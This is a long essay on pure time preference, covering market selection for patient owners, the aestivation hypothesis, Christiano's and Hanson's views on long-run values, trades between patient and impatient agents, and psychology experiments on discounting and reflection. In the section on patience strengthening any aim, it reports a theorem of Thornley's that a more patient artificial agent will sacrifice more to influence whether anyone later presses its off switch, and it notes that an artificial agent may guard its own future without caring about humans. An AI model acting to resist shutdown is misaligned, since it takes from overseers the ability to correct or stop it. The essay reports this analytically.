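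"That Is Not Dead Which Can Eternal Lie" proposes that advanced civilizations may be lying dormant until the universe is colder and they can compute far more. It predicts that civilizations that undertake projects on this scale will have very low discount rates, since impatient ones would never begin. For a civilization that counts calendar years, a 10³⁰-fold gain after 1.4 trillion years is worth waiting for only if its discount rate is below about five billionths of 1 per cent a year. But a civilization that can switch itself off may count only the time it experiences. The wait would then seem to last an instant, so even a fairly impatient civilization might choose it, and nobody would be awake to live through a dull present.

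The case for the long sleep depends not only on a low ρ but also on valuing computation by its total amount, so that the trillionth unit in a year is worth as much as the first. With logarithmic utility and ρ = 0, a civilization planning for T years would use 1/T of its energy each year, no matter how much more computation that energy could do later.

The physics is also in doubt. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, point out that a computer doesn't have to discard its entropy, or disorder, into the background radiation. It can put it into anything that isn't yet as disordered as it could be, and today's universe is full of such things. For example, an engine running between a hot body and a cold one can erase errors and put the disorder into the colder body until the two reach the same temperature. One bit of order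 then erases one bit of error at any time, so the computer gains nothing by waiting for the universe to cool.

On this account, a civilization has an incentive to wait only once it controls all the matter it can reach and has exhausted it. It would then gain almost nothing by using each small fall in the background temperature as it came, and far more by doing a single round of erasures at the end. Bennett and colleagues find that, until then, the cooling is an extra reason to take control of as much of the universe as possible. They add that the same holds for any activity that uses up order, such as galactic-scale art projects, and they are unsure whether the late incentive to wait would remain in a more realistic model of the cosmos.

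If they are right, a patient civilization's resources resemble a fixed stock that is equally useful whenever it is used. A civilization that weights all times equally would then give the present an equal share. A rush to control matter before somebody else does, as in Hanson's race between colonists, might still crowd out present enjoyment.

### What there is to lose in the present

People who fear for the present may be worried about what John Maynard Keynes called purposiveness, rather than about timing. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), he complained that purposive people care more about the remote results of their actions than about the quality of the actions themselves. The purposive man, he wrote, "does not love his cat, but his cat's kittens", and really only the kittens' kittens, and so on to the end of cats. He wants jam tomorrow and never jam today. Keynes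 looked forward to a time when other people would no longer feel obliged to applaud such a man. In a passage near the end of the essay, reprinted by The Marginalian (2012), he recommended practising "the arts of life as well as the activities of purpose".

The man Keynes described values each generation of cats only as a source of the next. He resembles an owner who gives later years more weight than earlier ones, or a trust whose charter never lets it spend. An owner with ρ = 0 counts an hour with the cat today as much as an equally good hour with the kittens later, so she does not have this fault.

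The philosopher Kieran Setiya describes something similar in his work on the midlife crisis. Some activities, such as writing a report or buying a house, aim at an end point, and finishing one removes it from your life. Others, such as going for a walk or spending time with friends, have no end point and are fully under way at every moment. For someone who lives only for the first kind, satisfaction is always in the future or the past. Setiya advises caring more about the second kind.

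That advice doesn't require a positive ρ. A walk is worth having because of what walking is like, not because it happens now instead of next year. Time preference affects which of two goods at different times a person chooses, while absorption is a way of attending to the one she has. A patient person can therefore be wholly absorbed in a walk that an impatient person would spend thinking about dinner.

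An hour is also harder to save than a pound, because she can sacrifice a walk for the future only by doing something productive instead. If she earned £20 in that hour and invested it for a century at 4 per cent, it would grow to about £1,000. But if she has logarithmic utility, ρ = 0 and a well-chosen plan, she or her heirs will by then consume about 50 times as much as she does now, so the £1,000 will be worth no more to them than £20 is to her today. She should therefore take the walk if she prefers it to £20 worth of other pleasures now. If she is the million-year planner living on £10 a year, she will rarely prefer it, so she will give up walks as well as the dinners. If full automation has made her labour almost worthless, she loses almost nothing by walking.

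An agent who cares equally about all times values today exactly as much as any other day, which is the best reply to the charge that low discounting takes the enjoyment out of the present. She loses only the extra concern that impatient people have for today, and this benefits her later days, each of which will be the present when it comes. She would lose more only if the benefits of waiting grew without limit, as they do for the owner of a wine that improves forever, or if competition rewarded saving more than equal concern for all times recommends.

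Competition may well do that, since zero has no special role in market selection. Suppose that machines do all the work, output is proportional to capital, and the return is 4 per cent. Owners who spend 2 per cent of their wealth each year use half of their income for enjoyment. If owners who spend 1 per cent displace them, that share falls to a quarter, and if trusts that spend a tenth of a per cent displace those, it falls to a fortieth. The rest of the income buys more machines. These steps resemble the cuts that tempted the owner with no final year, except that nobody has to judge them an improvement. The reward that would justify each round of saving never arrives, because thriftier owners hold the capital by then.

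Even then, the amount of enjoyment can keep rising while its share of output shrinks. As long as the return lasts, an owner who spends 2 per cent of her fortune each year will see it grow by 2 per cent a year, whatever the trusts do. She is in danger when growth runs into limits and the trusts begin to outbid her for land and energy, because if she sells land to pay for this year's dinners, she can't use it to pay for next year's. Some of the hoarders who buy the land may enjoy owning it, as the lover of wealth does, but if a trust with no beneficiaries buys it, nobody enjoys owning it.

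## What patient agents would pursue

An owner's ρ determines how she weighs one date against another, but not what she wants at any date. One owner with a low ρ of 0.1% might be saving to build hospitals, and another to build giant statues of himself. If they spend equally little and earn the same return, market selection favours neither.

### Patience strengthens any aim

Suppose an agent can gain control of something that will bring it one unit of utility a year for ever, starting 200 years from now. With ρ = 3%, it would give up at most 0.09 units of utility today to get it. With ρ = 0.1%, it would give up about 820 units, nearly 9,000 times as much. The calculation is the same for the hospitals and the statues, so patience increases both the good a kind agent would do for distant generations and the harm a cruel one would do. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) examines the philosopher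 Elliott Thornley's work on switching off AI systems. A theorem of Thornley's implies that the more patient an artificial agent is, the more it will sacrifice early on to influence whether anyone later presses its off switch.

On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2026, Trammell listed several reasons why someone might never have enough capital. Some people would like to live for ever and fill the universe with monuments to themselves. Others are in an arms race for political or religious influence, and a utilitarian might want to create as many happy beings as possible. The economist Alex Imas objected that most people's wants level off, and that past industrialists sought admiration and built libraries. But he had no answer to the suggestion that a few exceptions might be enough. Trammell thinks such people have always existed but haven't taken over the economy because their children squandered the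 money or their foundations spent it.

### Christiano's hope

The AI researcher Paul Christiano nonetheless expects selection for patience to favour altruism. In *Why might the future be good?* (2013), he describes two routes to a good future. Self-interested people may bargain their way to one, or altruists may use their influence to create one. He relies mostly on the altruists, because self-interested people have little reason to create large happy populations or to make sure later generations enjoy their lives.

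Christiano rejects the common view that competition breeds selfishness. Someone who wants a universe full of happy people will gather resources as eagerly as a rival who wants to fill it with copies of himself, and will spend them on happiness later. He thinks evolution has favoured selfish drives so far because animals cannot plan that far ahead and because children don't reliably share their parents' values. Among agents who can plan that far and pass on their values exactly, selection would favour concern for the distant future, whatever they wanted that future to contain.

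People's preferences about their own next few years would then lose influence, and what they want for the world in the long run would remain. Christiano thinks these long-run wishes are close to the moral ideals people profess. He guesses that, by his own standards, a future shaped by everyone's long-run wishes might be ten times worse than one shaped by his alone, but probably not a thousand times worse. He admits that his impressions come mostly from academics and intellectuals.

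The argument works best for mortals, because an agent that expects to be alive in the year 3000 can be both patient and selfish. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a Forethought essay co-written by the philosopher William MacAskill, makes this objection and adds that selfish desires may not level off. A person might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or want to keep collecting galaxies.

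Some evidence links patience with generosity. *Intertemporal Empathy Decline* cites an earlier finding that people who put a low value on money for socially distant others also put a low value on money for their future selves. Forethought's rough guess is that altruists are about ten times as common among people with a nearly unlimited use for resources as among people in general, though they could still be a minority of that group. Great wealth alone doesn't seem to make people altruistic. Forethought estimates that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, which is 6 per cent of what their $16 trillion could earn at a 5 per cent return.

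People's professed ideals for the distant future may also depend on how vaguely they picture it. Hanson has often discussed on Overcoming Bias a theory that people think abstractly about distant things and concretely about near ones, and one reader there suggested that they are more selfish about near ones. If so, an owner who had to plan for the year 3000 in detail might become as selfish about it as most people are about next year.

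When a reader questioned him, Christiano conceded a larger gap, which was that he had not dealt with the near term, when human values could change in important ways, particularly during a transition to machine intelligence. He expected people to manage this, with a probability between 50 and 90 per cent. If they failed, selection for patience would start from whatever the machines valued, and a survey of human ideals would be of little use in predicting the result.

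### Other people with long views

Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, doubts that people with Christiano's values would win even if nothing changed during that transition, because religious fanatics, Nazis and Maoists also care strongly about the distant future. Crawford models how several groups spread through a population, each gaining share when it grows faster than average. Long-term altruists start at 1 per cent and fanatics at 0.2 per cent, and everyone else cares mainly about the short term. If the altruists grow at a rate of 1.5 per period, the fanatics at 1.8 and the rest at 1, the altruists' share rises to just over 20 per cent and then declines. By the twentieth period it is about 1 per cent, and almost everyone else is a fanatic.

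These rates are invented, and Crawford doesn't think any fanatical group would keep such a lead for ever. In another version of the model, ten fanatical groups take turns growing fastest and lose ground between their bursts. The altruists grow at a steady rate that is never the highest at any moment, but over time they outgrow all ten groups. So Christiano's argument works only if altruism spreads faster than any one fanatical movement on average over the long run. Altruism may appeal to more people in peaceful and prosperous times, but fanatical movements have often spread quickly in times of fear, when people want a simple creed and a group to belong to.

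The number of altruists and fanatics may matter less than how much influence each one has. Altruists probably have better judgement and find it easier to cooperate, which should help them get what they want. Fanatics are more willing to seize power, silence opponents and use new technology without restraint, so even a small group could do great harm.

Crawford also thinks that altruists might lose to people with no long-range aims. Altruists consider how many people a mistake could hurt, know how little they can predict, and suspect that they would revise their own values if they thought for longer. All this makes them slow to do anything drastic. A person pursuing short-term interests may reshape an institution without such worries and affect the world for centuries. Crawford's example is Donald Trump's withdrawal of the United States from the Paris climate agreement.

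This hesitation does little harm in a market, because a cautious owner can keep reinvesting while she decides. The harm is much greater if someone else can decide first, for instance by fixing the goals of the AI systems that will run the economy. Forethought likewise warns that patient values may not have time to win if people soon make the major decisions and those decisions last. Even complete control by altruists would not guarantee a good result. Crawford notes that they might fail to give their AI systems the values they intended, or succeed and later discover that they had chosen the wrong ones.

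### Wanting descendants for their own sake

In his Overcoming Bias post *On Evolved Values* (2021), Hanson gives a bleaker answer than Christiano. Human desires are a jumble of habits that helped our ancestors leave descendants. With enough further evolution, he expects our descendants, biological or artificial, to know plainly that what they value is having more descendants, because a creature that understands this goal can pursue it in unfamiliar surroundings. He finds the prediction disturbing. Governments would not change the outcome much, because if a government decided who may reproduce, selection would favour those best at winning its approval.

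Christiano and Hanson agree about what a patient agent does while it is expanding, but differ over what happens when an altruist begins to spend. Suppose altruists start with nine tenths of all wealth and spend half a per cent of their fortune each year on making people happy, while a group that wants only to multiply reinvests everything at the same return. The second group catches up after about 440 years and owns 94 per cent of the wealth after 1,000. Altruists could avoid this by spending nothing until growth ends, as Trammell's donor does, but then many generations would get no help from them. They would also need to keep their values through centuries of behaving exactly like their rivals.

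Altruistic acts can survive if they strengthen whatever produced them. Hanson's example is someone who builds a useful bridge. If building it leaves her family and her culture with fewer descendants than their rivals, later generations will contain fewer people inclined to build bridges. He allows that in some circumstances the behaviour that leaves the most descendants may also serve other values, though those circumstances might not last. The only other way he sees to protect those values is for a strong government covering the whole civilization to stop evolution, but he thinks the risk of slow decay outweighs the benefit.

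### A future that nobody neglects

In *Long Views Are Coming*, Hanson welcomes the same kind of competition. He thinks the world's biggest problem is its failure to consider the long run, which leads people to tolerate avoidable extinction risks. Dominant actors with long views would end this neglect. He also regards the competition as a "race to the top". Every nation, religion, firm and family gains by learning to plan far ahead, so someone who teaches her own group to do it helps the world without having to arrange a wider agreement.

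Hanson's case is strongest for dangers that threaten almost every long-range plan. Someone who builds hospitals and someone who builds statues would both pay to deflect an asteroid. But learning to plan well also helps a tyrant who wants to stay in power for a thousand years. An artificial agent may want to protect its own future without caring whether humans survive.

Neglecting the future has one advantage that Hanson doesn't count. People who plan only a few years ahead leave their descendants fairly free to choose for themselves, whereas a patient owner has a strong reason to bind them. Hanson accepts that the dominant actors may fight over the direction of the future and that failures to coordinate may lead to bad outcomes. The powerful agents whose unfamiliar preferences make him hesitate are preferable to neglect only if what they want is better for later generations, and patience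 alone doesn't ensure that.

### Selling the far future

Patient agents can also gain control of the distant future by buying it, which Forethought suggests could be much faster than outgrowing everyone else. Suppose Fay and Gus both have logarithmic utility, and each has 100 units to consume now and a secure claim to another 100 in 500 years. Fay has ρ = 0.1%, so she gives the later date a weight of 0.61, while Gus has ρ = 1% and gives it a weight of 0.007. If they trade at the price that balances supply and demand, Gus sells Fay 96 of his later units for 23 units now.

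| | Before the trade | After the trade |
|---|---|---|
| Gus, now | 100 | 123 |
| Fay, now | 100 | 77 |
| Gus or his heir, in 500 years | 100 | 3.6 |
| Fay or her heir, in 500 years | 100 | 196 |

Each is better off by their own standards, and she gains control of 98 per cent of the later consumption in one afternoon.

Gus's consent does much to make this fair if he will still be alive in 500 years, but it doesn't show that the price was fair. Anything above 2.3 units would have left him better off by his own standards, so if Fay were the only buyer, she could have paid him about a tenth as much. Impatient sellers do far better when many patient buyers compete.

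An heir complicates matters, because she inherits 3.6 units instead of 100 and had no say in the bargain. One reply is that the claim belonged to Gus, and parents may generally spend what they own. That reply is easier to accept while a child with no inheritance can earn a living. In an interview for Forethought's *Will automation cause runaway inequality*, Trammell explains why inheritance would matter far more once machines do the work. A seller's heir could then be poor for life because of a bargain an ancestor made centuries earlier.

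If every generation's utility counts equally, the trade does more harm than good. Gus's heir loses 16 times what Gus gains, and Fay's heir gains too little to make up for this, because extra units add little utility for someone who already has plenty. A rule that let families sell only part of their distant claims would protect heirs like Gus's, much as the ban on borrowing protects wages in Becker's model, but Gus would vote against it.

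Somebody also has to honour the bargain for 500 years. If there were a 1 per cent chance each year that all claims to the later units would become void, Gus would still sell 98 of his later units, but he would get only a fifth of a unit for them, most of his reward having been lost to the insecurity of the claims.

The buyer's goals may affect what happens to the seller's heirs. Fay can share what she bought with them if she cares about everyone alive in 500 years, but she probably won't if she wants statues. *Being specific about empirical beliefs that push for more patience* proposes trades between patient and less patient small donors, similar to bets on when advanced AI will arrive. These trades don't put anyone's inheritance at stake, but they could still affect whether the money helps people now or later.

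Differences in patience are only one basis for trade between groups with different values. Forethought imagines most people turning the Milky Way into a comfortable human utopia while a utilitarian minority takes the other galaxies, which gives each side nearly everything it wants. AI systems might help by finding such bargains and writing contracts that both sides can trust. But two groups that weigh all times equally and can always use more resources have little to offer each other, unless they find a use of the same resources that satisfies both. For example, worshippers of two rival gods would gain less from trading with each other than from trading with an environmentalist. Selection for patience may therefore make compromise harder once the impatient have sold their shares.

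Such owners might turn to threats. Forethought describes an agent who doesn't care about animals but threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless someone who does care gives up resources. If suffering counts for more than happiness, carrying out even a few threats could cancel much of the good in the future. Patience could also make threats more tempting, because an agent with ρ near zero would accept a large loss now to extract payments that last for a million years.

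## What idealized reflection would endorse

Whatever patient agents pursue, losing impatience looks more like an improvement if people who fully understood the change would welcome it. Philosophers disagree about what full understanding requires, and their accounts can be compared using two imaginary people. Hugo spends most of his pay in the first week of each month and regrets it in the last week. Iris has a steady ρ of 2 per cent and keeps to her plans. She would give up one good evening now for two later ones only if the later ones came within 35 years, and this has never troubled her.

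### Four accounts of reflection

Richard Brandt proposed in 1979 that a desire is rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind without anyone pressing values on them. Each payday, Hugo would picture the empty account and the cancelled plans at the end of the month. If his urge to spend then faded, it would fail the test. Iris would picture a dinner at 70 as clearly as tonight's, and if she still wanted tonight's more, her preference would pass. Brandt thus turns the dispute into a prediction about how a particular person's desires would change, and the answer may differ between people.

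Allan Gibbard objected that vivid thoughts can also weaken good desires. A civil servant may stay honest by not dwelling on what a bribe would buy. Similarly, if Hugo pictured tonight's restaurant as clearly as the end of the month, he might spend even more.

John Rawls's account of deliberative rationality (1971) applies to whole plans. A person's best plan is the one she would choose after careful reflection on all the relevant facts, including what it would be like to carry out each plan. She should also have no cause to reproach herself later, however things turn out. Hugo fails this condition because he reproaches himself every month. Iris is harder to judge. If her savings earned no interest and she had logarithmic utility, she would spend twice as much at 30 as at 65. At 65 she might weigh both ages equally and feel that her younger self had treated her unfairly. But Rawls had already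 declared pure time preference irrational, so anyone who deliberates as he requires must give up Iris's 2 per cent time preference before she starts, and his account therefore provides no independent evidence against it.

Peter Railton (1986) identified a person's good with what a fully informed, clear-thinking version of that person would want the actual one to want. In his example, a traveller who feels ill wants a glass of milk, unaware that he is dehydrated. If he knew, he would want his actual self to drink clear fluids. Such advice can take the actual person's weaknesses into account. An impatient person's better-informed self might want him to set up a transfer to savings on payday, since he can't count on becoming patient.

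Iris's adviser knows every year of her life equally well, but she may still want some years to count more than others. If she imagines herself in Iris's present position, with Iris's present concerns, she may endorse the 2 per cent. If she surveys the whole life from no particular date, no year is nearer to her than any other, so near bias disappears, but only because of how we set up the thought experiment.

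Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (2004), a proposal for what a powerful AI system should aim at, extends the idea to humanity as a whole. The system would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought longer and were more like the people they wish to be, then act on the wishes that agree. Hugo wishes he were more patient, so the procedure would favour patience for him, but Iris has no such wish. If informed people still discounted at different rates, their wishes would conflict, and the procedure would support neither moving everyone to zero nor keeping everyone at 2 per cent.

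### Whether reflective people wait longer

All four accounts probably count against Hugo, while the verdict on Iris depends on what reflection would do to her. Psychologists have studied related questions, but mostly with people who discount far more than she does.

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer at once that the ball costs 10 cents, though a moment's checking shows that it costs 5. Frederick (2005), in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, gave this problem and two others to 3,428 people, mostly American undergraduates. He compared the choices of the 33 per cent who solved none of the problems with those of the 17 per cent who solved all three.

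| Patient choice | Solved none | Solved all three |
|---|---|---|
| $3,800 next month over $3,400 this month | 35% | 60% |
| $140 next year over $100 now | 22% | 37% |
| $1,100 in ten years over $100 now | 47% | 57% |
| $100 in ten years over $9 now | 40% | 46% |
| $100 a year for 25 years over $1,000 now | 52% | 49% |
| A 45-minute massage in November over a 30-minute one in two weeks | 28% | 27% |
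| Having a tooth pulled today over waiting two weeks | 59% | 65% |

Anyone who refuses to wait a month for the extra $400 is discounting at 280 per cent a year, which is hard to justify. The groups differ less when the delay is ten years. Frederick suggests that a thoughtful person can find good reasons to take money early when the wait is that long, such as inflation or the chance that the payer will default.

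The groups did not differ significantly on the massage and the tooth, which he included to measure pure time preference. Another item does suggest a difference, since people who solved no problems would pay $4.54 on average to have a book arrive overnight instead of in two weeks, while people who solved all three would pay $2.18. So there is good evidence that reflective people avoid very costly impatience over short periods, but only mixed evidence that they have a lower ρ.

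These comparisons are between different people, so they do not show what would happen if a given person reflected more. The problems also require arithmetic (*Cognitive Reflection Versus Calculation in Decision Making*, 2015), so high scorers may just be better at calculating interest. Earlier research on children gives another reason for caution. Frederick notes that preschoolers who waited longer for a treat later did better in university entrance tests, but only if the treat had been visible and nobody had suggested a way to distract themselves. In the other three versions of the experiment, the children who waited longer did worse.

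### Pictures of an older self

Other researchers have tried to change people's patience directly. Parfit allowed that neglect of one's later self might come from a failure of imagination. In *Increasing Saving Behavior Through Age-Progressed Renderings of the Future Self* (2011), Hershfield, Goldstein and colleagues tested this idea in four experiments, using software to show people their own faces as they might look at about 65 or 70.

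| What the two groups saw | People | Result with own aged face | Result in the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own aged or present face in a virtual mirror | 50 | $172 of an imaginary $1,000 put towards retirement | $80 |
| Own aged face or a stranger's aged face | 21 | More patient over three tasks combined | Less patient |
| Own aged or present face, smiling or frowning as the choice changed | 42 | 6.8% of pay saved | 5.2% |
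| Own aged or present face with a fixed neutral expression | 40 | 6.2% of pay saved | 4.4% |

All four differences are in the direction the researchers expected, but the groups were small and the evidence from the first two experiments is borderline. The first result is statistically significant only if one ignores the possibility that aged faces reduce saving, and the second just misses the usual threshold. The retirement decisions were also hypothetical.

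A much larger trial, reported in *Saving for retirement* (Robalino, Fishbane and colleagues, 2023), used the real savings of 48,853 Mexican account holders over one month in 2018. Half received messages that invited them to take a selfie, see it aged by about 20 years, and decide how much to save so that the person in the picture could live well. The other half received ordinary reminders to save. The researchers chose two main outcomes in advance, signing up for regular deposits and making any voluntary contribution, and the pictures had no significant effect on either.

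In an analysis that Robalino and colleagues added later, 412 people in the picture group made a one-off contribution, compared with 355 in the other group (1.7 per cent against 1.5). They reasonably consider the messages good value because they cost so little. But only 28 per cent of the people who received an invitation took a selfie, so the trial is better evidence of the effect of sending such messages than of the effect of looking at one's older face for a long time.

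Longer exposure has not made people lastingly more patient either. Van Gelder, Tettero and colleagues (2026), in *Stimulating Future-Oriented Thinking and Goal-Achievement Through the Future Self*, assigned 321 Dutch students to three groups. Two groups spent three weeks interacting with a version of themselves ten years older, one through a phone app and the other in virtual reality, while the third only set goals. The first two groups identified more with their future selves afterward. They also maintained their concern for the future while the third group's declined, but six months later all three groups had similar levels of concern. The programme had no significant effect on impulsivity at any stage.

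Small laboratory experiments have generally had better results. The review *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting* covers 11 that tried to strengthen people's connection with the future or their future selves, and 10 of them reduced discounting. In one set, the experimenters told participants that a person's identity stays constant over time. If Parfit is right that a person's links to her later selves weaken, this message is partly false, and any patience that depends on it might disappear under full information.

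### Imagining future events

A related method asks people to imagine specific events in their own future, such as a holiday or a family party, before they choose between a smaller sum soon and a larger one later. *Promoting Farsighted Decisions via Episodic Future Thinking* (Rösch, Stramaccia and Benoit) combined 174 results from 48 articles and found an average effect of 0.44 standard deviations, which remained significant after correcting for publication bias. An effect of this size would make the average person who imagined the future more patient than about two thirds of the comparison group.

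The finding has also been replicated. Tunney and Raybould (2022), in *Thinking about neither death nor poverty affects delay discounting*, repeated three earlier experiments and confirmed only the one on imagining the future. In one of the others, 189 people wrote about either their own death or dental surgery. The original experimenters had found that thinking about death made people more patient, but this time it made no significant difference. A fully informed person would surely have mortality in mind, so more information does not always mean more patience.

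Patience seems to depend on what people imagine, as well as how vividly they imagine it. O'Donnell, Hollis-Hansen and Epstein (2018), in *Mix and Match*, found that 160 people were more patient after imagining future events than after recalling recent ones. Duff, Olsen and colleagues (2024), in *A fragile effect*, found in three experiments that recalling vivid memories did not reliably reduce discounting.

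### Making the present vivid too

Most of these experiments make the future vivid and leave the present as it was, so it proves little if people then favor the future. *Improvements in episodic future thinking methodology* (Hollis-Hansen, O'Donnell and colleagues, 2019) reports that the comparison group commonly thinks about recent events, from one to 12 days in the past. This shows that vivid thought in general isn't responsible for the effect, but not what would happen if people pictured tonight's pleasures as vividly as the future.

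The experimenters made only the later reward more vivid. That can be defended when the immediate reward is already in front of people, like a cake on the table, but the people in these experiments were mostly choosing between sums of money. Someone who picks $20 today over $30 next month is not looking at whatever the $20 will buy, so neither reward is vivid to begin with.

Some evidence suggests that a good imagination increases the appeal of present rewards at least as much as that of future ones. In *The Vivid Present*, Parthasarathi, McConnell and colleagues (2017) expected people with vivid imaginations to be more patient. Among 154 people, those with more vivid imaginations instead discounted the future more steeply, although vividness accounted for only about 6 per cent of the variation in discounting. The researchers also had 20 people practise picturing their goals for four weeks,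 while 18 others practised relaxation. Afterwards the imagery group discounted more steeply than the relaxation group, but the groups had differed somewhat beforehand, and the change within the imagery group was not statistically significant.

Two of the experiments by Hershfield and colleagues come closer to a balanced comparison, because each group saw a face while deciding how much to save. In the version with changing expressions, one group saw images of their own aged faces grow happier as they saved more, and the other saw their present faces grow sadder. The first group saved more. But no third group decided without seeing a face, so we can't tell whether the aged face increased saving, the present face reduced it, or both. We also don't know which group saved closer to the amount its members would want on reflection.

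A fairer experiment would have four groups, which picture the later good, the earlier good, both, or neither. Brandt's test corresponds to the group that pictures both. If its members were as patient as those who pictured only the later good, this would support the idea that impatience comes from a failure of imagination. If they were no more patient than those who pictured neither, this would count against that idea.

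Even this experiment probably could not distinguish Iris from an heir with ρ = 0. The questions in the study by Parthasarathi and colleagues offered up to $34 at once or up to $35 after at most 180 days. Waiting that long for $35 instead of $34 earns about 6 per cent a year, so if Iris had no other reason to discount, both she and the heir would wait. Nearly all the impatience measured in such experiments is far above 2 per cent. They can therefore suggest that reflection would help Hugo, but they provide almost no evidence about whether a small, steady ρ would survive it.

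### Why the reflective self should have a say

In 2005 the philosopher David Enoch asked why anyone should consult an idealized self. If there is a fact about how much the future matters, whatever anyone thinks, then we consult idealized reflection for the same reason we consult a more accurate watch, which is to get the right answer. But many people who appeal to idealized reflection believe that value depends on our attitudes. They cannot give this reason, because on their view there is no independent fact for better-informed attitudes to get right.

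They could answer that people want to be guided by informed desires. Hugo plainly does, since he already wishes he could stop. Iris may too, in which case she should take it seriously if a clear picture of old age would change her mind. But then reflection has authority over her only if she wants to follow it. She might be willing to correct a factual mistake and still see no reason to defer to a future Iris whose preferences had changed for other reasons.

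Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that nobody could be fully informed in the way these accounts require. A person can appreciate some facts about a life only if she has the character that goes with it, and no one can have every character at once. To compare an heir's life with her own, Iris would have to know what it is like to expect another thousand years. If she somehow lived both lives, the first would affect how she experienced the second, and the order might change her verdict. By the end she might also be so different from the original Iris that her advice would have little authority over someone with 50 years to live.

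Sharon Street doubts that reflection must lead everyone to the same conclusions. She has defended Parfit's man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays, arguing that someone whose strange values are fully coherent makes no mistake. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post that opposes her, describes one of her interpretations of the case, in which the man's preferences change at midnight, so on Tuesday he regrets having scheduled an agonizing operation for that day. The earlier and later stages of his life then conflict, much as Hugo's do, but Iris's do not.

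If the only test is whether someone's values are consistent, Iris passes. So do an heir with ρ = 0 and Clara, whose ρ of −3 per cent gives each year more weight than the one before. The test gives Hugo a reason to change, but it does not show that replacing Iris with the heir or Clara would be an improvement.

### What the origin of an attitude can prove

Tracing impatience to an unreliable source would not settle the matter, because the same objection applies to patience. Natural selection helped to make people impatient, and it would have done so whether or not a nearer dinner is really worth more, so the strength of Iris's preference is poor evidence that it is. Market selection would likewise have made the owners of wealth patient whether or not all times deserve equal weight, so the patient heirs' conviction is equally poor evidence for equal weight.

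In 2006 Street developed a general argument of this kind against moral realists, who believe that some things are valuable whatever anyone's attitudes are. Evolution has had a great influence on what people value. If that influence had nothing to do with the facts about value that realists believe in, any match between our values and those facts would be a remarkable coincidence. Realists may reply that our ancestors survived partly because they could detect those facts. Street answers that a better scientific explanation is that certain attitudes led people to behave in ways that left more descendants, whether or not the attitudes were correct.

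She concludes that value depends on the attitudes of those who value things. On this view, an attitude's origin does not discredit it, and Iris and the heirs may each keep theirs if it survives scrutiny against everything else they care about. A realist who has no other evidence must distrust both attitudes. Either way, the argument from origins applies equally to both sides, so it favors neither.

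Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer replied in 2012 that Street's argument doesn't undermine every moral belief. They put most trust in a belief that seems self-evident after careful reflection, that other careful thinkers share, and that can't plausibly be explained as the product of evolution or another process that doesn't tend to produce true beliefs. They think selection easily explains why people favour themselves and their families, but not why people believe that everyone's good matters equally, since that belief would probably have left its holders with fewer descendants.

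Concern for strangers in the year 3000 would escape for the same reason. Concern for one's own later years is less secure because it obviously helps people survive. Still, the biological models give little reason to expect a person to weigh all those years exactly equally. The reply therefore supports neutrality between people of different times more strongly than it supports neutrality within a life.

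The third condition also means that agreement among the heirs would be weaker evidence than agreement today. Sidgwick judged that all times count equally before any market had spent centuries selecting people who thought so. If every rich owner in the year 3000 agrees with him, their agreement won't support his view, because owners who disagreed would have lost their wealth whether they were right or wrong. An argument that the heirs could give to an impatient person might help, for instance that mere distance in time is arbitrary, but Iris can assess that argument now.

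### Where reflection and selection part

If the argument from arbitrariness persuaded Iris, her ρ would fall from 2 per cent towards zero, which is also the direction in which market selection usually pushes. But she would have no reason to go below zero. With a ρ of −2 per cent, she would give up two good evenings now for one in 35 years. That reverses her present preference but is open to the same objection, since it still depends on dates alone. Market selection can favour going below zero because it rewards whoever's wealth grows fastest, and an owner can often make it grow faster by saving more than equal concern for all times would recommend.

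Market selection and reflection can also disagree before impatience reaches zero. In a growing economy, Anna, who weighed all times equally, still lost out to the less patient Ben because her θ was higher. An optimist who saves more because he overestimates his returns would lose his advantage, since reflection would correct his mistake. Someone who hoards money out of rivalry might, on reflection, wish she cared less about her rivals, but the market would reward her for continuing to hoard.

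Even when reflection and market selection lead to the same average ρ, reflection does so by changing people's minds, while market selection only changes how much they own. Iris's descendants might still agree with her, but they would own much less of the world.

A new argument would affect reflection and market selection differently. If a philosopher discovered an excellent reason to favour the present, people who reflected on it would become more willing to spend. Their share of wealth would then shrink faster than before, even though they were right.

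In practice the processes may be hard to separate. Patient owners could pay for schools, books and advisers that teach patience, as the households in Hayashi's model pay for their own children's education. Their pupils would hear real arguments and might accept them for good reasons. But wealthy people would have chosen which arguments to support, so the pupils' agreement would be better evidence than a shift in wealth but worse than agreement in an open debate.

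### Whose reflection counts

Suppose that Iris and an heir both reflect as well as anyone can, and that Iris keeps her ρ of 2 per cent while the heir keeps a ρ of zero. If only the reflection of people alive today counts, replacing Iris's outlook with the heir's is a loss. But earlier generations could have said the same about us. At the average rates in Stefanski and Trew's model, a delay of about five years halved the weight of a benefit in 1300, and by 2000 it took about twelve years. Few people today would regret the change, even if people in 1300 would have rejected it after full reflection.

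But our approval of that change proves little, because the change produced us. If we let the survivors decide, almost any change that leaves them satisfied will count as an improvement. Clara's heirs, for example, might see the age of equal concern as shockingly wasteful. Some of the winners may have no view to consult, since a trust that can never spend its money has a charter but no attitude to the present.

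How much the disagreement matters depends on the length of the period. Suppose Iris and the heir each have to divide a fixed stock that earns no interest over 60 years, and both have logarithmic utility. The heir uses the same amount every year. Iris begins with about 1.7 times that amount and ends with about half of it. By the heir's standards, Iris's plan is as bad as a 6 per cent cut in every year's consumption, and the heir's plan is about as bad by hers. They could easily tolerate this difference, and each would have little reason to convert the other.

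Over a thousand years they could not. Iris now plans to consume about 20 times the even share in the first year and almost nothing in the last centuries. To the heir, this is as bad as living on about a thousandth of the even share throughout. To Iris, the heir's even plan is as bad as losing about six sevenths of her planned consumption every year.

If different people live through those thousand years, their reflection matters as well as Iris's and the heir's. People in the last centuries would object to Iris's plan, however calmly she had arrived at it, and people in the first century would object to a plan that left them almost nothing so that a fund could grow. It is reasonable to let Iris's reflection settle how she spreads enjoyment over her own life, but her contentment gives her no special authority over how much other people should receive.

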